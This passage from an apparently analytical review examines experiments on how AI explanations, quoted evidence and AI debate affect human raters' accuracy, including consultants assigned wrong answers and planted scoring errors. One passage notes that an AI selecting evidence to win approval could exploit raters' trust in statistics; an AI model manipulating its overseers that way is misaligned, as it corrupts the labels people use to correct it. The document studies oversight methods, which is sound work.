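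Average accuracy was almost the same with ChatGPT's explanation as with the passages, but the explanation helped more when ChatGPT was right and misled people when it was wrong. When ChatGPT was right, people who saw its explanation were right 87% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% with the passages and 49% with no help. Many who saw the explanation said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Giving people both the passages and the explanation was not significantly better than giving them the passages alone, and their accuracy was 43% when ChatGPT was wrong.

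### Ten groups of raters and one AI fact-checker

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger experiment on a task closer to real rating work. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common verdict as the AI's verdict and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

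This AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But its confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the sentences, and it judged only 60.5% of those correctly, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of them. Using the raters' majority vote for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

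The main experiment tested whether the AI could help raters judge those 280 sentences, even though it judged them less accurately than the raters did. The researchers recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, eight saw different parts of its output, and the last saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. All the groups could search the web, and the AI came with warnings that its information might be misleading.

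The table gives the results for the three most informative groups. Jain and colleagues do not report the fullest version's accuracy on the sentences where the AI was wrong, but it follows from their other figures.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
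| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

A caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, which would make the gain from evidence 4 points instead of 6. The lower unaided accuracy, which gives the 6-point gain, is probably correct because it appears in the statistical appendix and fits the accuracies on the two kinds of sentence.

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This result is not very strong, because the researchers compared each of nine kinds of help with no help, and one of nine comparisons can easily reach that level by chance. Quoted evidence was also not significantly better overall than the version with reasoning and verdicts.

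The harm from showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict is much better established. Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw both were significantly less accurate than unaided raters (p < 0.001), whether or not they also saw the AI's confidence. Raters who saw only the verdict and confidence were also less accurate (p = 0.042). The verdict alone lowered accuracy too, but not significantly. The experiment can't measure harmful reversals because each group had different raters.

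Search results without the selected quotations left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.7%. The AI's selection therefore seems to have been useful, although it also let the AI choose what raters read. In the cases labelled "AI's verdict wrong" in the table, the quotations may still have been good evidence from which the AI drew the wrong conclusion. Raters who saw only the evidence could then draw the right one. Jain and colleagues recognise this limitation. Their result shows that hiding an AI's faulty reasoning can help, but not that raters can resist badly chosen evidence.

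### How the best kind of help depends on the AI's accuracy

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If the AI is right on a share q of the items, raters with its help are right on a share a of those items, and they are right on a share b of the rest, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = qa + (1-q)b$$

The next table applies the accuracies from the experiment to different values of q.

| Share of items on which the AI is right | No assistance | Evidence | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts |
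|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| 60.5% (the 280 sentences) | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| 75% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

On these figures, reasoning and verdicts begin to help when the AI is right about 53% of the time, and they work better than evidence alone once it is right about 74% of the time. A company that tested both versions on ordinary items might therefore choose the one with reasoning and verdicts, then find that evidence alone worked better on the difficult items it sent to people.

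The calculation assumes that raters' accuracy stays the same as q changes, which is unrealistic because sentences on which the AI is confident tend to be easier for people too. Still, Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller kinds of help did work better than evidence when the AI was more confident. In those cases, however, the AI alone was more accurate than raters with any kind of help. When an AI is reliable enough for its verdict to be the best help, raters gain mostly by copying it, so developers could use the verdicts directly without paying raters.

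Gemini 1.5 Pro is long obsolete, and a current assistant would be right more often. That would favour showing verdicts if the only aim were high average accuracy, but it would not make the remaining mistakes easier to catch. At 90% in the table, raters who see the verdicts have the highest overall accuracy but still approve more than half of the AI's errors.

### What changed when raters had more practice

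To see how accurate combined AI and human verdicts could be, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with quoted evidence, this time from anyone who had taken part before. The majority verdict of these raters was correct on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Using their verdicts for the difficult sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% when unaided raters judged the difficult sentences.

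The unaided ratings in that comparison came from the first round, before the raters had much experience, so experience may explain some of the difference. A third round supports this. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones, up from 67.3% in the second. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the fullest output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

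When the researchers again combined the raters' majority verdicts with the AI's, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with raters who saw quoted evidence and 88.9% with raters who saw the fullest output. They chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to make any combined method look more accurate than it is.

The researchers attribute the change mainly to practice, since many of the raters had worked on earlier rounds and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Weaker raters may also have been less likely to come back. Either way, a company that tests an assistant on new raters can't assume it will still help them months later. Raters who have learned to find good sources gain little from an AI that does the searching, but a wrong verdict from the AI can still mislead them.

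Paying raters for accuracy helped less than giving them practice. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among raters working without the AI, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049) but had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much whether or not they could earn the bonus.

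### Showing raters both sides

One way to keep an explanation from misleading raters is to pair it with an argument for the opposite verdict. Jain and colleagues tried this with the last of their ten groups. From the AI's 50 attempts at each sentence, they picked the best one that ended in "accurate" and the best one that ended in "inaccurate", and showed raters both. The AI didn't write either output in reply to the other, so the procedure was much simpler than the interactive debates in other experiments.

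Raters shown the opposed outputs were 64.9% accurate, slightly less than unaided raters and significantly less than raters given quoted evidence (p = 0.003). The opposed outputs did not cause over-reliance, but they also did not help where the AI's usual verdict was right. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue for an assigned side. Raters also had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help, and may have ignored it.

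In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion about showing both sides. They gave high-school graduates answers that the AI model DeepSeek R1 had produced for mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The participants knew the basics but would have struggled to solve most of the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict.

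Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the others also saw either an argument that the answer was right, the model's full reasoning trace (the text it produced while working towards the answer), a summary of that trace, or arguments for and against the answer.

The paper reports each group's recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted, and its precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were right, these give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

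$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

The group that saw only the answer had a recall of 60.9% and a precision of 53.3%, so they accepted about 53% of the wrong answers (60.9 × 46.7/53.3).

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
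| An argument that it is right | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments both ways | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues also directly state the shares of wrong answers accepted, as 54.2%, 58.0%, 54.0%, 51.0% and 46.9%. These differ slightly from the other set of figures, probably because the two sets cover slightly different numbers of participants.

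The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone, but its figures don't support this. The share of wrong answers accepted rose by 2 and 5 points. Each share rests on fewer than 100 verdicts, so even if all the verdicts were independent, a difference between two groups would need to be about 14 points to stand out clearly from chance. The verdicts were not fully independent, because each person gave four. The main text reports no significance tests.

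The paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, gives the opposite result. It was highest for people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with a one-sided argument and 41.9% with a reasoning trace. One-sided arguments and traces led people to accept more answers overall, but most of the additional answers were right.

Palod and colleagues also conclude that only arguments both for and against an answer truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but participants were just as accurate with the reasoning trace (60.4% in both cases). On problems that participants said they could not solve, where they were most like lay raters, accuracy was slightly higher with the trace (58.9%) than with the two-sided arguments (56.7%). Participants accepted the smallest share of wrong answers when they saw the two-sided arguments,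 but the 11-point gap between these and one-sided arguments could be due to chance.

People were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. Those who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and were correct in 55.8% of their verdicts. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and were correct in 66.7%. So a company that chose an assistant by asking raters which was most helpful might pick the most persuasive one.

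### A test with a larger sample

Much better evidence for showing both sides comes from an experiment on reports of illegal content. EU law requires online platforms to let users report illegal posts and explain why they think the posts are illegal. For *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a mock social network and recruited 450 people in Germany. Each person saw two illegal posts among ten harmless ones and had to choose the provision of German criminal law that applied. The participants judged posts by people rather than AI answers, but like raters, they had to apply rules that most of them did not know well.

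A third of the participants worked without AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. The researchers planted the same errors for both groups with AI help, so that the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. In the group that saw arguments for and against, the wrong provision had the strongest supporting arguments.

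When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments both ways chose the right provision 74.0% of the time, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion. With 150 people in each group, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, which did not differ significantly. Arguments both ways increased the median decision time from 204 to 236 seconds.

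The advantage was greatest when the AI suggested a plausible provision close to the right one, and much smaller when its suggestion had nothing to do with the post. Even without counterarguments, people could more easily spot an irrelevant suggestion. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote for their reports, and people who saw both sides were no more restrained in asking for posts to be removed. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people choose the right category more often when they see the arguments for other categories.

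The main text doesn't report accuracy for the participants without AI help. It therefore shows that presenting arguments for both sides is safer than presenting a single suggestion when the AI is wrong, but not whether either is better than no help.

Three of the experiments allow a direct comparison between one-sided help and arguments for both sides. The last column shows the share of items the AI would have to get right for both kinds of help to work equally well, calculated from the formula for overall accuracy.

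| Experiment | AI right: one side / both sides | AI wrong: one side / both sides | Equal overall when the AI is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 87% / 73% | 35% / 56% | 60% |
| Palod and colleagues | 75% / 68% | 42% / 53% | 61% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 87% / 82% | 46% / 74% | 86% |

In all three experiments, showing both sides made people more accurate where the AI was wrong and less accurate where it was right, though the loss was not significant in the experiment on illegal posts. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people in all three would label more items correctly with one-sided help. A company might still prefer to show both sides if it cares more about catching the AI's errors than about average accuracy, for example when checking medical advice.

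ChatGPT's two-sided explanations also show how the method can fail. When prompted to argue that a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre was true, ChatGPT produced an explanation that ranked him third in career wins. Its explanation for the other side correctly ranked him fifth. A reader with no other source had to guess which rank was correct. Si and colleagues found that two-sided explanations did not significantly outperform plain Wikipedia passages, where a reader might have been able to look up the rank.

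### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence helps raters only if they look at it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to an AI's sources. The researchers instead put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict, where people could open it with a click.

In the experiment, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. The verdict was correct for half of the claims. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, for example because two sources conflicted. A third group received no real explanation. All three groups could open the two documents the AI had used. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

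The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict:

| | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People used wrong verdicts far less often than right ones in every group. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the evidence, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. People also seemed to rely on the AI's certainty, using 62.6% of its high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of its low-certainty ones, although it was right equally often in both cases. And a rater who chooses to do more research may still record the wrong label.

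Explanations did reduce how much people read. Of those who received no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who received an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who received one of the uncertainty. Adding an explanation to evidence therefore calls for caution, because some raters will read the explanation instead of the evidence. In this experiment it did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents directly and people could check them against the source.

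Task design also matters. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and gave them unlimited time. Several participants concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study how people used the AI, so they changed the question and set a five-minute limit. A company that wanted independent labels might do better to keep the original question and unlimited time, though it would have to pay for the extra time.

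The researchers also removed the names of the sources so that people couldn't rely on familiar ones. Many participants objected and tried to judge the sources from their language and format. Some trusted a document more because it contained statistics, even though they didn't know who had compiled them. An AI that selects evidence to win approval could exploit this by choosing passages with impressive numbers.

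## Experiments with two AIs arguing before a human judge

In a debate, each AI can answer the other's arguments, which the two-sided explanations described so far don't allow. Debates have made human judges more accurate in several experiments, though the benefit varies greatly with what the debaters know and what the judge can check.

### From short debates to hidden texts

In the earliest experiments, arguments for competing answers did not make judges more accurate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked judges hard reading-comprehension questions about a story and showed them one or two turns of argument. The judges could also skim the story within a time limit, so the debaters knew little more than the judges did.

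In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave the debaters a bigger advantage. The debaters could read and quote from the story, but the judge could not see it (information asymmetry). People played all the roles. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argued for an assigned answer (p = 0.04 for the difference). The researchers estimated that accuracy could not have gone much above 92.5%.

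AI debaters did not reproduce this result. Judges were right 78% of the time after an AI debate and 80% after an AI consultancy, which is not a significant difference. The AIs quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of the text they quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. They were also bad at arguing for wrong answers, which made AI consultancy look safer than it would be with a skilled consultant.

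AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues again hid the story from the judge. People who read the AI debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. The debates also raised AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

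Much of this gain comes from giving judges information they lack. Someone who has not read a story can do little better than guess, so almost any genuine quotation from it will help. But raters who judge medical advice already have opinions about medicine, and no hidden text contains the answer.

Later experiments dropped the hidden text, and debate helped less reliably. Carro and colleagues summarise two of them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer the question directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two further experiments asked human judges about real-world claims and recorded what the judges believed beforehand.

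### Judges with firm beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges whose beliefs might interfere with their judgment. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptics who believed that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

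The judges decided whether claims were true, for example that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of patients hospitalized with COVID-19. They gave a verdict and a confidence level, went through three rounds of argument, and then answered again. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, which the judge could question. The AIs could cite reliable web pages to support the true version of a claim and misinformation to support the false one. The judges could not look at the sources themselves.

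Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After 448 consultancies, it was 60.0%.

The improvements reported in the abstract, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, are the gaps between each group's accuracy after debate and its accuracy after consultancy. The gap for sceptics was not statistically significant. Compared with their own first answers, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The gap is wider for mainstream judges mainly because they did worse after consultancy.

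Even this difference between the groups may be due to chance. After consultancy, the odds that a mainstream judge was right were 0.70 times the odds for a sceptic, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.10. After debate, they were 1.10 times the sceptic's odds. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy in the effect of a judge's beliefs (p = 0.13). The safest reading is that debate helped both groups by a similar, modest amount.

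In consultancy, judges whose first verdict was right kept it only 49.3% of the time when a wrong consultant argued against it. The researchers report that debate made switches from a right verdict to a wrong one less common.

Consultancy also left judges with misplaced confidence. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome:

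$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here cᵢ is the confidence in verdict i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so a developer would have learned more from judges who always reported 50%.

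The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a select group with more practice, which could account for some of the 10-point gap.

The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is better evidence because both figures come from the same people judging the same claims. But thoughtful people may also learn more from a debate than ordinary raters would.

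The latest version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports that debate's lead over consultancy was 4% to 10% across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the lower figure presumably comes from the climate claims.

The debaters mostly argued over evidence. Two AI models that classified the arguments found conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies, and rarely found emotional appeals. Supporters of debate hope for roughly this, but conflicting evidence is useful only if the judge can tell which evidence to believe, and these judges had to decide from the AIs' descriptions of the sources.

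### Judges facing unfamiliar science

Most people already had opinions about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues instead chose ten developments in science and technology that they expected to be less familiar, including mirror-image molecules, controlled nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Their results cover 507 people in five experiments. Each person judged one question and agreed not to look anything up.

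The researchers first asked about a general belief, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then asked a specific question that people would tend to answer based on that belief. For supersonic aircraft, one account was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably choose the second account, which is false.

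The judge recorded an answer and a confidence level, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than GPT-4o. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. One pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The judge then answered again.

In the consultancy experiment, the judge questioned one copy of the model instead. The table gives the results as numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages.

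| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

Debate's gain was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Debate corrected a slightly smaller share of the judges who started out wrong than consultancy did (35% compared with 41%), but far fewer of those who started out right switched to the wrong answer (4 of 38 after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy). Judges' confidence nevertheless rose more after consultancy.

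The consultancy figures suggest that most judges simply believed the consultant. Suppose that half of the judges who first answered correctly, and half of those who didn't, met a wrong consultant, and that no consultant talked anyone out of the answer it was defending. Wrong consultants would then have changed the minds of 18 of the roughly 20 initially correct judges they met, and right consultants would have changed the minds of 16 of about 20 initially mistaken ones. Judges would have ended up right about 91% of the time with a right consultant and 6% with a wrong one.

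If so, a consultant that was right more than about 60% of the time would have led to more correct answers than debate did. Several AI models answered these questions correctly more than 80% of the time without help, so an AI free to defend the answer it thought best would probably have been right well over 60% of the time. Experimenters make the consultant wrong half the time to learn what happens when nobody can assume that it is honest. Debate has a clear advantage in that situation, but not necessarily when the consultant is usually right, as the break-even points for one-sided and two-sided explanations also showed.

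### How much the low starting point explains

The debate judges began with an accuracy of 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. This seems to have been bad luck, since participants in the other four experiments started between 50% and 52%. A group that starts below 50% can improve just by becoming less attached to its mistakes. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, their accuracy would have risen by about 9 percentage points, more than half of the reported gain.

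They clearly didn't do that, because nearly all the judges who were right at first stayed right. A more realistic comparison assumes that 23 judges changed their minds, as in the experiment, but that those who were right and those who were wrong were equally likely to switch. On average, 13.5 of the 54 mistaken judges and 9.5 of the 38 correct ones would then have switched, and accuracy would have risen to about 46%. By this estimate, the low starting accuracy explains about 4 of the 16 points.

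Of the 34 people who changed their minds after consultancy, 16 went from wrong to right. By the same calculation, about 17 would have done so if the changes had nothing to do with the truth.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive than the gain, because 92 people answering by coin toss would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The difference between the final accuracies after debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance.

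Two of the group experiments provide more data. Their 232 participants also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. One set improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, and neither change was significant alone. Adding these people to the original 92 gives:

| | 324 people who read a debate |
|---|---|
| Right at first | 157 (48.5%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 58 |
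| Changed from right to wrong | 25 |
| Right at the end | 190 (58.6%) |

The 10-point gain from a baseline near 50% is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is probably a fairer estimate of the effect than the 16 points in the paper's abstract, and it is closer to the 7 points in the COVID-19 experiment.

Nobody answered the question twice without reading anything in between, so the experiments can't show how much people would have improved just by thinking again. The consultancy group also had a chance to think again and did not improve, but a persuasive consultant could have cancelled out any benefit from doing so. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

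Labels with an accuracy of 58.6% would be poor. After reading the debate, about four in ten people still chose a statement built on a false premise, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. In this one, by contrast, one AI cited Concorde's first passenger service and the other denied that any such aircraft worked, and a judge who had never heard of Concorde could not check either claim.

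Judges' confidence was somewhat useful for identifying the better labels. In the sample Carro and colleagues used for this analysis, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence after the debate was at least 85. But only 27.6% of judgments met that cutoff. A developer who kept only those labels would have to collect about 3.6 labels for every one kept, and a quarter of the kept labels would still be wrong.

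### Whether a correction carries over to related questions

Using a debate to correct one label is expensive, but the debate would be worth more if the judge also learned something that improved later labels on the same subject. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, people were asked about an accident in 2000. One answer said that a commercial flight had crashed, and the other said that a test flight had crashed and shown that such aircraft were not feasible.

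These judges were right on 58.4% of the new questions, almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question the debate had covered. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the true figure could be no better than guessing. The interval for the difference between the two groups was also wide, from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

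The debates made it fairly easy for the benefit to carry over from one question to the next. The researchers required each debater to argue consistently from its general claim, so the debater defending the false answer had to keep claiming that supersonic aircraft didn't exist. A judge who rejected that claim could work out the answer to the next question. Medical facts are often less connected. For example, learning that antibiotics don't cure colds does not help a rater judge advice about lung surgery.

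People who began with the true general belief did no better on the new question after the debate (70.7%) than on the first question before it (73.2%). Those who began with the false belief went from 31.3% to 47.9%. If the benefit carries over, it seems to go mainly to people who started out mistaken, but this difference between the groups was not significant either.

### Voting and discussion

Developers often collect several labels for each item, so Carro and colleagues examined the effect of pooling answers from judges of the same debate. They formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had already judged the same debate alone, rather than running a separate experiment on voting.

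The majority answer was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, that is a difference of only two groups out of 72, which is too small to choose a method by.

Voting added little beyond what each person had already learned from the debate. Under Condorcet's formula, three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time, the rate in the combined sample of 324, should reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, and the groups did almost exactly that well.

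Voting was still unreliable when most members of a group started with the false general belief. In those groups, the majority answer was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, up from 19.4% before it.

Discussing the debates raised people's confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

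Pooling separate answers is also cheaper, since raters don't have to be online at the same time. A company that used discussion would pay for the extra time, and the discussion might make raters more confident in their labels without making the labels more accurate.

### Why opposed outputs failed in one experiment

Debate helped the judges in both of these studies, but the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment did not benefit from reading two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The obvious difference is that those outputs did not reply to each other. However, neither debate study tested whether replies matter by showing some judges the same arguments without them, and other differences may matter more.

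One difference is how much the AI knew. Jain and colleagues' AI was less accurate than unaided raters on the sentences in question, so it had little knowledge to pass on. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew the right answer to most of the science questions, and the judges did not. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising right answers.

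The judges' other sources of information also matter. Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web, while the people who judged science debates could not look anything up and began at about the level of guessing, so almost all their facts came from the debate. Debate might have helped them much less if they had first spent five minutes searching the web.

The experiments also used different baselines. Jain and colleagues compared raters who had AI help with other raters who could do their own research, while the debate experiments compared people's answers with the answers they gave before receiving any information. A briefing can show an improvement much more easily against the second baseline, because a neutral note or a list of search results might have produced the same improvement.

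Neither study of human judges included such a note. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) in which a debate between several AI characters changed people's beliefs no more than ordinary search results did. The debate did offer some protection to people especially prone to bias. A company choosing between debate and simpler briefings would need to compare them directly, with the same facts available in each.

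### AI judges with implanted beliefs

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI models to judge debates instead. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects AI judges as it corrects people. Without special instructions, the models already knew most of the answers, and debate had mixed effects. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

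To create mistaken judges, the researchers wrote a false general belief into a model's instructions, for example that supersonic aircraft had never been built. They gave other copies of the model the true belief. The table shows both groups' accuracy on the specific questions before and after reading a debate, with the human judges for comparison.

| Judge | True belief: before | True belief: after | False belief: before | False belief: after |
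|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% | 70.2% | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | 99.5% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 94.9% | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% | 100% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.5% | 20.2% |

People with a false belief improved by 24 points. The best AI judge improved by 17, and two AI judges became less accurate. Debate moved the answers of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 closer to their implanted beliefs, whether those beliefs were true or false.

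An implanted belief differs from one a model acquired in training. The judge had instructions to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see which debater was right. The results are weak evidence about how a model would handle its own mistakes, but they do show that an instruction can outweigh a good argument.

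Claude Sonnet 4 reacted differently to a single consultant. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it held the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it held the false one. Like the human judges, it seems to have moved toward whatever the consultant defended.

Three small open-source models strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Even without an implanted belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. A developer can detect this bias by showing the judge every debate in both orders, but averaging the results will not make a weak judge accurate.

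Discussion could make AI judges worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels that did not have to agree, outvoted copies tended to give in to the majority. Those with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

Panels did better when they combined different models that had been given different personal backgrounds. The accuracy of seven-member panels of this kind rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so it is unclear which change helped.

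Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of people in their study. After debates, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. For the 78.5% result, the debaters also knew the judge's background and could tailor their arguments to it. Accuracy was 77.3% when they did not know it, so tailoring did no visible harm.

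These AI judges were still poor substitutes for the people they imitated. On the same COVID-19 debates, a model given a person's background and beliefs agreed with that person's verdict 66.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model without that information did about as well, at 67.9%. A developer who tested a debate procedure only on simulated raters could easily miss the claims that real raters misjudge.

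## Experiments in which the information is wrong or meant to mislead

AI consultants arguing for wrong answers talked many judges out of correct ones, but the researchers didn't control which claims the AI made. In other experiments, researchers have controlled whether the information people receive is true, or checked its accuracy afterwards. Most of this work concerns the public's beliefs about news, conspiracy theories and politics, but one experiment comes close to real rating work.

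### Planted errors in an AI's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked twelve experts with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first rated the videos alone, then saw an AI's score and reasons for each rating, marked how much they agreed, and could change their own score. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores rather than copy them. The experts did not know that the researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

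The researchers kept 26 planted errors that an expert could verify from the video alone. The experts caught 44% of them, meaning they rated their agreement with the score 1 or 2 out of 5. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

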